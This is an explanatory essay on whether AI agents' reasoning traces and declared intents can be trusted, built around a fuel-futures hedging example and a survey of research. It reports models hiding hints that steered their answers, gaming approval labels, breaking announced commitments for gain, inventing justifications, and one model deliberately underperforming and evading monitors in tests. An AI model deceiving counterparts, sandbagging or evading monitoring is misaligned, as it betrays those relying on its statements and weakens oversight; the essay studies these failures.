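# Reasoning traces as evidence of intent between AI agents: how far declared intentions can be trusted, gamed and checked

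## What a declared intention is and what the other agent can see

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as placing an order or making an offer, and carries them out through software tools. When two agents trade or negotiate, one can state the purpose of its action, either in free text or as a fixed label such as HEDGE or SPECULATE. This stated purpose is its declared intent, and the other agent, the counterpart, must decide whether to believe it. People and firms have always faced this decision with one another. Language models differ in that many of them write out working text before they act. This text, the reasoning trace, looks like a record of why the agent acted as it did, and so like evidence about whether the declared intent is true.

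### One order, two explanations

A haulage firm must buy 100,000 barrels of fuel in three months and does not know what the price will be. It can protect itself with futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for delivery on a later date. Suppose each contract covers 1,000 barrels and the futures price moves dollar for dollar with the price of the firm's fuel. Then 100 contracts match the firm's need exactly. If fuel rises by $10 a barrel, the firm pays $1 million more for its fuel and gains $1 million on the contracts. If fuel falls by $10 a barrel, it saves $1 million on fuel and loses $1 million on the contracts. A position that offsets a risk the holder already has is called a hedge.

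With 250 contracts, the firm holds futures on 250,000 barrels but needs only 100,000. The futures on the other 150,000 barrels don't offset any need, so they are speculation, a position held to profit from a price change, which adds risk instead of removing it.

| Contracts held | Net result if fuel rises $10 | Net result if fuel falls $10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
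| 250 | +$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |

If the price changes by Δ dollars a barrel, the result of a firm with N contracts changes by (1,000N − 100,000) × Δ dollars. This change is zero at 100 contracts. Above 200 contracts, the term in brackets exceeds 100,000, so the firm runs more risk than if it had bought no futures. An order for 250 is therefore part hedge and part bet, and neither label alone describes it.

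A counterpart that sees only the order cannot do this calculation, because the order does not include the 100,000. A larger firm that needs 250,000 barrels would send the same order to hedge its full need. A small order does not prove much either, since 100 contracts are a pure bet for a firm with no fuel to buy, and a firm that wants 250 can buy 100 here and 150 from someone else. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) makes the general point that agents see one another's actions but not the intentions and constraints behind them, and that the same action can come from hedging or from speculation.

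Knowing the firm's fuel needs would help a great deal, and financial regulators base their definitions of hedging partly on such facts. But a firm that needs 100,000 barrels might buy 100 contracts and plan to sell them as soon as the price rises by $5, leaving its fuel bill uncovered from then on. On the day of the trade, its position would be identical to an honest hedger's, so knowing its fuel needs would not distinguish the two.

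The difference affects the price the counterpart charges. A hedger buys futures because it needs fuel, but a speculator may be buying on good information that fuel is about to rise, in which case the dealer will lose. A careful dealer charges more to cover that risk. The difference also affects credit risk. After a $10 fall, the firm with 100 contracts owes $1 million and will save the same amount on fuel, although the loss on the futures may fall due before the saving arrives. The firm with 250 contracts owes $2.5 million against the same saving. Inside a company, the counterpart often has to decide whether to approve a trade, as in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, where an AI Trader submits proposals to an AI Risk Manager. A counterpart that cannot tell hedgers from speculators tends to protect itself by treating everyone as a speculator, and the honest hedger then pays too much or gets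 no trade.

### Three things called intent

The word "intent" covers three things in this trade. The stated purpose is the text itself, such as the label HEDGE or a sentence about covering the spring fuel bill. The plan is whatever lets an observer predict the agent's later actions, such as holding the contracts until the firm buys its fuel or selling them after a $5 rise. The cause is the chain of numerical operations inside the model that led from this prompt to an order for 250 contracts rather than 100.

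An agent's stated purpose can match its plan even if the plan isn't why the agent stated that purpose. Suppose that training rewarded an agent whenever a risk manager approved its orders, and that orders marked HEDGE won approval more often. The agent may then write HEDGE on every order. If the firm needs fuel and the agent holds the fuel contracts until the purchase, the label matches the plan, even though the agent didn't choose the label because of the fuel. If the same agent worked for a firm with no fuel to buy, it would still write HEDGE on an order that was a bet.

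In most dealings the counterpart needs to know the agent's plan and the firm's exposure. The dealer's price and the lender's risk depend on what the agent will do next and what else the firm holds, not on which internal operations produced the order. Those operations become important when circumstances change, because two agents with the same plan this week may act differently once the price moves or the rewards change. An agent that hedges because its firm needs fuel will stop when the need ends, but one that has merely learned to produce approved orders may not. A counterpart about to grant a year of credit has more reason to care about this difference than one making a single small trade, who can usually ignore it.

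### Can the text stand for an intention?

There is a well-known argument against reading a model's text as a report of its state of mind. Developers train language models to produce text that fits its context, and a sensible-sounding reason fits a trade proposal. The model will therefore supply one whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the model. An article from FirstPrinciples applies this argument to reasoning traces, which it says can be plausible stories that meet human expectations while hiding how the model actually reached its answer. Bańka and Chudziak rely on a milder version from research on explainable AI, in which an explanation is constructed and may be selective or misleading.

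How far the argument applies depends on how the text was produced. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, distinguishes two cases. (A "chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.) When a user merely prompts an ordinary language model to think aloud, the resulting text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers train reasoning models, by contrast, to work at length in text before they act, and these models carry out part of their reasoning in the trace. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues from there, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. Like a calculation on paper, the trace can leave things out, but it is hard to falsify freely and still reach the right answer.

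The usual reply to the argument is that a counterpart does not have to know what, if anything, the agent "really" wants, only whether the words "sell after a $5 rise" in a trace make a sale after a $5 rise more likely. Researchers who monitor AI systems already think in these terms. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) use a definition of monitorability that refers only to how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Traces have done well by that standard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading them can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

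The reply seems right for pricing a fuel trade, provided the correlation between text and action was measured in similar circumstances. A safety team that reads traces in private is in different circumstances from a dealer who will set a price by them. It also matters which text the dealer has. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Lee, He and colleagues asked models to solve problems while obeying a rule about their wording, for example to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules only 2.7% of the time in its trace, against 61.9% in its final output. A declared intent is a final output, so if those figures are any guide, an agent can shape it to suit a reader much more easily than it can shape its trace, at least for that model.

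### What reaches the counterpart

The company that provides the model and the firm that deploys the agent stand between the model and the counterpart, and either can withhold the trace. An order for 250 contracts can arrive with the full trace, a reasoning summary, a typed label or nothing. The full trace might show the agent comparing 250,000 barrels with a need for 100,000 and then remarking that fuel looks cheap. A reasoning summary, a shortened version that some providers return in place of the trace, might include only the statement that the agent bought futures in view of its fuel costs, which would be true of either a hedge or a bet. A typed label, a single field in a fixed format that a program can read, would contain only the word HEDGE.

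At present the full trace rarely leaves the provider in readable form. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible "thinking" of its Claude models is never the raw chain of thought. Developers can choose to receive a summary, and many models return an empty field by default. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned the full trace. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, adds that a different model writes the summary and that the thinking model never receives it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the Claude 4 models return the full trace in encrypted form, so a trading partner could hold it but not read it.

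OpenAI similarly withholds raw reasoning from developers, according to a company guide whose examples use the older o4-mini model. Developers can request a summary or receive encrypted reasoning to pass back in later turns. The main exceptions are models that anyone can download and run. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, notes that the company's downloadable gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning text. A firm that runs such a model can show its trace to a trading partner, but the partner would have to take the firm's word that the text is genuine and complete.

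Developers withhold traces partly for commercial secrecy, since a rival can train a cheaper model on them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls this a secondary motive and says the main one was to protect the trace from supervision. If a developer rewards a model for good results and leaves the trace alone, the model has no direct incentive in training to keep bad ideas out of the trace. Once customers can read the trace, the developer comes under pressure to train it to look good, and the model then writes it for readers, like any other public output.

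The trace is informative partly because the agent's trading partners do not read it. If dealers started demanding traces and giving better prices when the traces sounded like hedging, firms would prefer agents that produced such traces. Within a few rounds of training, the trace would be about as trustworthy as the label.

### Astra and reasoning that leaves no text

Even a complete trace is not a complete record of the computation. In September 2026, a dispute began over how much one leading model's traces leave out. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in the model, known as "recurrent depth" or "looped transformer", improved its performance and would also make it reveal less of its "thinking".

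A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text in small units called tokens through a stack of layers and then produces the next token. If its reasoning doesn't fit into one pass, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back. This writing is the trace, so reasoning that fits into one pass doesn't appear in it. A looped transformer sends its intermediate numbers through some of the same layers again before it produces a token. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that runs through all 22 of its blocks of layers twice, for 44 processing steps per token where an ordinary model of its size would have 22. Because a looped model does more work between tokens, it may need to write less.

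Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a trace, and that looping only adds computation before each token. This is clearly true of Astra, since OpenAI monitors the traces it writes. Raschka is disagreeing with Kahn (2026), who in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* describes the looped design as one whose only readable output is the final answer. Pachocki responded to Kahn's report by stating that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, and notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. OpenAI has not confirmed it either, and in December 2026 draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,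 still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. Several of the researchers Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the method further until no readable reasoning remained.

Whatever the design, Astra's traces give a reader less information than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its trace than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors on sabotage tasks. The card also rates Astra as better behaved overall, and most of the evasion results come from tests that asked for evasion. Raschka links the decline in monitorability mainly to shorter and less informative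 traces, which may simply come with a more capable model.

Evidence beyond Astra also supports the trend. Pachocki and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without a written trace as their underlying text prediction improves, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can increase its control over its trace. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that more such training reduced control, so the question is unsettled, but Astra fits the later finding. Pachocki's essay describes another difficulty, which bears directly on trade between agents. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and because developers have to supervise many of those messages, the distinction between private reasoning and public statements has begun to weaken.

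A simple deception needs little hidden reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested what models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the span for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A person needs only a few seconds to notice that 250 is more than 100 and that HEDGE is the label that gets approved. An agent could therefore mislabel the fuel order and leave no sign of it in its trace.

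### When a label is cheap talk

Most counterparts, then, have only the declared intent as evidence. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it takes no resources to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. If two agents must pick the same terminal for a delivery and have no preference between north and south, the message "north" is cheap talk but believable, because neither gains by misleading the other.

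The fuel order is different because the two sides want different things. Say the dealer offers hedgers a discount of $5,000. The firm with 100 contracts writes HEDGE to get it, and so does the firm with 250. Since every order now has the label, it gives the dealer no information. A dealer who notices this will withdraw the discount, and the honest firm will lose $5,000. Adding a paragraph of explanation changes little. Bańka and Chudziak rightly count the computation needed to write one, but a false paragraph takes about as much as a true one, so the dealer still can't use it to tell the firms apart.

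HEDGE is more than cheap talk to the extent that the dealer can check what it claims. The dealer can check that the firm needs 100,000 barrels if there is a supply contract or a record of past purchases to inspect. On the day of the trade, no such document supports the claim that the firm will hold its futures until it buys the fuel. For that claim, the dealer has only the agent's word and whatever is known about how often agents do what they have written.

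## Does the action follow from the stated reasoning?

An agent can act against its stated reasoning without trying to deceive anyone. It can misjudge a number, draw a conclusion that its figures don't support, or leave out of its trace something that changed its decision. A dealer deciding how far to trust a HEDGE label needs a rough idea of how often such mismatches happen when the agent has nothing to gain from them, because any dishonesty would add to that rate.

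In the fuel trade, the agent reasons that the firm needs 100,000 barrels and concludes that it should buy 100 contracts. It then turns that conclusion into an order, and either step can fail. An outsider can rarely check the reasoning in a real market, because nobody can say for certain what the right order was. Some researchers have therefore turned to poker, where a computer can work out how good a hand is.

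### A poker table with a reference answer

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play simulated Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), raise the bet, or check (pass, if there is no bet to match). Wang ran 200 hands with each of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, none of which is a leading model today. The same model played all four seats, with different prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision on its own line.

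The simulator compared each action with a reference action, which depends on two numbers. Equity is the probability that the hand will win, which the simulator estimated by dealing out the unseen cards 500 times. The pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call. If a player must pay C chips to call and the pot already holds P, the pot odds are C / (P + C). Leaving later bets aside, a call with equity e earns an average of

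e × P − (1 − e) × C

chips, which is zero when e equals the pot odds. A call of 10 chips into a pot of 50, for instance, has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. A hand with an equity of 0.42 then earns 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips. Wang's rule is to fold when equity is below the pot odds, to raise when it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and to call in between.

### From conclusion to action

Earlier poker research suggested that models often do not act on their own conclusions. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, called this a "knowing–doing gap". In one example, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, reasoned correctly that it should fold a three and a ten, and then raised. They also had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 traces from each of five models for agreement between reasoning and action. Each model's average score was between 1.53 and 1.88 out of 2.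 These scores do not show whether a model drew the wrong conclusion or failed to carry out the right one.

Wang separately measured how often agents acted against their own conclusions, using two methods. The first used a simple program that searched the agent's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as its conclusion. By this method, Haiku acted against its conclusion in 26.4% of cases and Flash-Lite in 22.0%. The second method took the conclusion from the line marked DECISION, and the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure by the second method was 1.4%, although only 62% of its responses included the line.

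So most of the apparent mismatch came from the program that read the text. An agent that weighs two actions mentions both, and the last one it mentions may be the one it rejected. The program also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. The same problem would arise with trading agents. If a trace reads "this covers the spring fuel bill, and at this price it would even make a decent speculation", a program that takes the last keyword will record a bet. A counterpart that wants to compare labels with orders should ask for the label in a separate field.

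However, the agent writes its decision and then the action in the same response, with no time to change the decision and nothing to gain by changing it. A mismatch below 2% shows that these models copy a decision accurately from one line to another. We can infer little from it about whether an agent will keep to an announcement after another player has relied on it and breaking it has become advantageous.

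### From reasoning to conclusion

To examine the earlier step, Wang had Haiku write four labelled lines before each action, giving its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. This produced 1,928 complete responses over 150 hands. The action agreed with the reference in 62.1% of them, and Wang could sort 653 of the 731 disagreements by cause.

In 37.8% of these errors, the agent had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15. Another 28.8% were borderline, with numbers close to a threshold. In the remaining 33.4%, or 218 decisions, the numbers were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. In one of these hands, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It copied out the rule that any equity above 0.217 requires a raise, but then called. It explained that a raise was not justified because the hand had only marginal strength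 against several opponents.

All but one of the 218 misapplied rules (99.5%) led to a more cautious action than the rule required. Haiku's equity exceeded the threshold for a raise by 0.19 on average, so the errors were not just a failure to compare decimals. Wang's explanation is that cautious wording such as "marginal strength" overrode the arithmetic. In a further run, Wang told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically, without remarks about the quality of the hand, and said they must raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. Misapplied rules fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The drop shows that a firm order works, but because the agents received both instructions together, it doesn't show that the cautious wording had caused the errors.

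DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely had this problem. It misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its complete responses, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. About half of its errors came from poor estimates of equity, and most of the large misestimates were too low. A counterpart therefore can't apply one model's error rate to another.

Wang argues that misapplying a rule counts as a failure even if the rule is bad poker, because the check compares the agent's decision with the agent's own rule. That is right, but the prompt supplied the rule and told the agent to write it down. The rule is also crude. When there is no bet to match, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Good players check many such hands. Because the rule requires so many raises, there is far more room for cautious errors than for bold ones, which probably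 accounts for part of the 99.5%.

In the hand with an equity of 0.42, the agent wrote down why it called, so someone who read the whole text would have expected a call. A program that read only the equity, the pot odds and the rule would have predicted a raise, because it would have missed the sentence that contradicted them. This counts against replacing an agent's prose with a few fields that a program can check.

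Explanations seem to fit the facts less well as decisions get harder. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker and write a short explanation before each action. Other language models then checked 2,427 of these explanations against the cards, the odds and the action taken. They classed an explanation as "rationalized" if it contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that the decision depended on. The share of rationalized explanations was 31% before any shared cards were on the table and 61% after the first three appeared. It was 77% for high-risk actions and 38% for the rest.

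The TriEx team also ran a fixed set of rules alongside the AI auditors. The rules gave much lower figures for the first two stages, 15% and 27%, but failed every high-risk action, so the risk itself probably triggered those failures. Neither kind of audit can show why a model acted. A poor justification for a raise may still be the model's real reason for raising. The team also points to Alpha Arena, a case closer to the fuel order. In this contest, language models traded cryptocurrency and stocks in live markets, and their explanations, too, often diverged from their trades.

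### Reasons that never reach the trace

All these checks compare an agent's action with something it wrote or with the state of the game, so they can miss a consideration that influenced the action but never appeared in the text. To find such an omission, researchers have to change the consideration themselves and see whether the action changes too.

In April 2025 Anthropic published an experiment of this type that later researchers have copied. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, some placed it in data attached to the question, and some came with a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely influenced it, and an honest account of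 its reasoning would mention the hint. In those cases, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Another part of the experiment is closer to a trading agent that has learned which label wins approval. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote an argument for why the wrong answer was right. The researchers rewarded only the answer and had not taught the models to conceal anything.

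Anthropic noted that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that omissions might be rarer on harder tasks. Choosing a HEDGE label is also an easy task.

Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. By the main measure, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

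These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) showed this by scoring the same 10,276 traces in two ways. One method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
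|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's data list this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All of these | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is widest for the professor. Models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but in almost half of the cases Sonnet judged that the written argument did not rest on it. Similarly, a trading agent can write that an order "also reduces our fuel exposure" when the exposure had no influence on the order. A keyword search would count that sentence as evidence of a hedge.

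The choice of scorer changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Differences between scorers also make progress hard to judge. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, but 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the scorer. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the tests, so we can't conclude from the higher scores that traces became more honest.

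Young's comparison of reasoning traces with final answers matters more to a trading partner. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out almost everything. Either way, a partner that receives only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

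Few comparable figures exist for today's leading models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some evaluations but measure different things, and Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover the subject systematically. Newer models still follow planted hints, but outsiders usually see only a summary of their reasoning. When a hint goes unmentioned, they cannot tell whether the model or the summary left it out.

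Models can also depart from their instructions, openly or silently. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when the task requires it. With what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its traces that the source was misinformation before departing from it. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its traces usually covered the structure of the document and never mentioned the departure. Both are older models. A firm could meet the same two failures if it told an agent to cover its whole fuel need. One agent might cover half and write that it distrusts the futures price, while another might cover half and write only about delivery dates. The firm could correct the first agent after reading one trace, but it would have to count the contracts to discover the second agent's shortfall.

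### Which sentences affect the result

Besides omitting things, a trace may contain much that has no effect on the action. A model could settle on an order at the start and fill the rest of the trace with reasons. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested this in November 2026 on a small open model, a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1.

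The model played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each game lasted 30 rounds against an opponent with one of five fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's previous move (tit-for-tat). After every sentence of the trace, the researchers read off the probabilities the model assigned to each type of opponent and to each move.

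They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions for the later text shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Because nearby sentences always affect each other somewhat, they counted a later sentence as dependent on the deleted one only if the shift was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart. This let them set aside "performative" sentences, whose removal makes no real difference to what follows. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, the model's later sentences about the opponent depended on the sentence noting its steady cooperation.

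Overall, the traces affected the model's choices. Against the opponent that always cooperated, the best move is to defect, and the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.27 before any reasoning to 0.83 at the end. The model usually settled on a view of its opponent before it chose a move, and it typically settled on the move only in the last few per cent of the trace. This is evidence against the model having decided at the start and justified the decision afterwards.

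Reasoning could also make the model's choices worse. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the better strategy, the probability of the best move fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong view of this opponent, the model had reached the right view earlier in the same trace and then reasoned its way to the wrong one. Someone who read only the first half of such a trace would have predicted a different move from the one the model made.

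Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also looked for ideas that were active inside the model but missing from the text. They used a tool that translates the model's internal numbers at each point in the trace into the 20 words it is closest to producing. In 73.9% of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploited" appeared in these lists but never in the trace. For words about punishment and retaliation, the share was 70.6%. The model may well have been weighing the danger of exploitation without writing about it. These omissions are probable but unproven, because listing 20 words at every position in a long trace gives many chances for a match, and the researchers did not test whether removing the idea of exploitation from the model would change its move.

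A trace can be incomplete and still help to predict an action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa; for example, a monitor can reach the right verdict from a trace whose faithfulness nobody has verified.

### What a matching HEDGE label leaves open

Suppose the fuel agent concludes that it should buy 100 contracts, writes HEDGE and orders 250. Wang found this kind of failure in fewer than 2% of poker decisions. It is also the easiest kind to catch, because anyone who knows the firm needs 100,000 barrels can see that the order is too large for a hedge.

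A misapplied rule is harder to notice. The agent might correctly work out that the firm needs 100 contracts, remark that the market looks uncertain, and buy 60. All 60 are hedges, so the label HEDGE is true, but 40,000 barrels remain uncovered, and a $10 rise in the price per barrel would cost the firm an extra $400,000 on them. The dealer who sold the contracts has no reason to object, but a lender who took HEDGE to mean that the firm had covered its fuel bill has misjudged the risk. The poker results do not indicate whether such errors would lead agents to hedge too little or too much, since one agent might think it cautious to buy fewer futures and another to buy more.

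When a trace omits a reason, the label can still match the order. The agent buys the 100 contracts the firm needs and writes HEDGE, but its trace never mentions that it bought because it expects the price to rise. Like the plan to sell after a $5 rise, this reason does not show in the position on the day of the trade. To detect it beforehand, someone would have to vary the forecast and the fuel need separately and see which changes the order.

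## Do agents keep announced intentions when breaking them pays?

The poker agents gained nothing by going against their own decisions, but the fuel agent might. Suppose it tells a lender that the firm will hold its 100 futures contracts until it buys the fuel, and the futures price then rises by $5 a barrel. Selling at once would bring in $500,000 but leave the fuel purchase unhedged. The lender needs to know whether the agent will still do what it announced.

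Jerick Shi of Carnegie Mellon University and several co-authors tested this in 2026 with cheap-talk games, in which an agent announces an action and may then choose a different one. Every player knows the exact payoffs. This is rarely true in a market, but it lets the researchers calculate what an agent gains by going back on its announcement.

### A dinner bill

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. If all five order the cheap dish, the bill is $10 and each diner comes out $3 ahead. If one of them switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16 and everyone pays $3.20. The diner who switched comes out $6.80 ahead, and the others $1.80 each.

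Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, define the gain from deviating as

(the agent's best possible payoff if the others do what they announced) − (its payoff if it does what it announced too).

A diner who has announced CHEAP gains 6.80 − 3.00 = $3.80 by ordering the more expensive meal instead. The gain is the same whatever the others order, because switching always adds $5 of enjoyment and $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill. If all five switch, each ends up with $2 instead of $3.

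The researchers used six games of this kind.

| Game | Choice | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | CHEAP or EXPENSIVE dish | Value of own dish minus an equal share of the bill |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go, otherwise −5; staying pays 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
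| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the total contributed |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort, minus 2 times own effort |

In the April study, each game ended after a single choice. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is a leading model today. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. They covered every possible combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models deviated from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3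 Flash.

The right baseline for these figures is 66.7% rather than zero, because that is how often, on average, an agent that ignores its own announcements would deviate from them. The scenarios cover every announcement equally, so such an agent would still match its announcement by chance half the time in games with two actions and one time in six in games with six. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%, and in the Diner's Dilemma it ordered EXPENSIVE whatever it had announced. The average for all nine models is only ten points below that baseline. The announcement did affect some models, however. In Public Goods, Qwen3-30B contributed the announced number of tokens in every scenario.

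Some deviations hurt nobody. Suppose an agent and two others fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The agent has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each, which makes 10, so everyone would end up with nothing. If the agent catches 1 instead, it gets a fish and the others keep theirs. Shi and colleagues call such a deviation "win-win", because the agent gains and the group is no worse off. A "selfish" deviation, such as the switch to EXPENSIVE, benefits the agent and harms the group. An "altruistic" one helps the group without benefiting the agent, and a "sabotaging" one helps neither.

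When a scenario allowed a win-win deviation, the models made one 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. A lender would care most about the selfish kind, since a firm that sells its contracts early takes the profit and leaves the lender with more risk. The selfish rate varied widely between models. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took virtually every selfish opportunity in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B passed up most of them.

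### Promises the models never made

In this study, the researchers chose the announced actions instead of letting the models choose, so that every model would face the same scenarios. Each action appeared in the prompt after the words "You publicly announced". The researchers argue that a model willing to break an assigned announcement would probably also break one it chose itself.

That doesn't follow, because an agent that writes its own announcement can announce what it already intends to do, and would seldom announce a catch that destroys the lake. An agent may also give little weight to a commitment it merely finds in its instructions. The nearest business equivalent is an agent that takes over an account and finds the open position already marked HEDGE. We would want it to honour the label, but if it doesn't, we learn little about how it treats labels it writes itself.

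The researchers also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking an announcement. They had GPT-5.1 score the reasoning behind each of 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale. Adding up their results for all models gives the following totals.

| Score | What the reasoning contains | Deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 10,132 | 49.6% |
| 2 | Mentions the announcement but not the change | 885 | 4.3% |
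| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 6,085 | 29.8% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 967 | 4.7% |
| 5 | Reasons about secrecy, game theory or others' likely deviations | 2,359 | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most deviation is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. The totals support this only weakly. The models were aware of 46% of their deviations if a score of 3 counts as awareness, and of 16% if it doesn't. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced over a quarter of the deviations and rarely mentioned the announcement. Without them, the share scoring 3 or higher rises to 58%. The prompt also asked for "brief reasoning", and a brief answer can easily leave out the announcement. The researchers add that some providers filter the reasoning they return.

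One of the highest-scoring answers shows a different problem, because in it Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a choice it had not made. The researchers had assigned it an announcement of 0 fish, and it caught 5. It wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The model had invented an intention to fit an action attributed to it, and the judge scored the result as strategic awareness. Someone who read that account in a log could easily mistake the invented plan for a confession.

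### Private plans and public announcements

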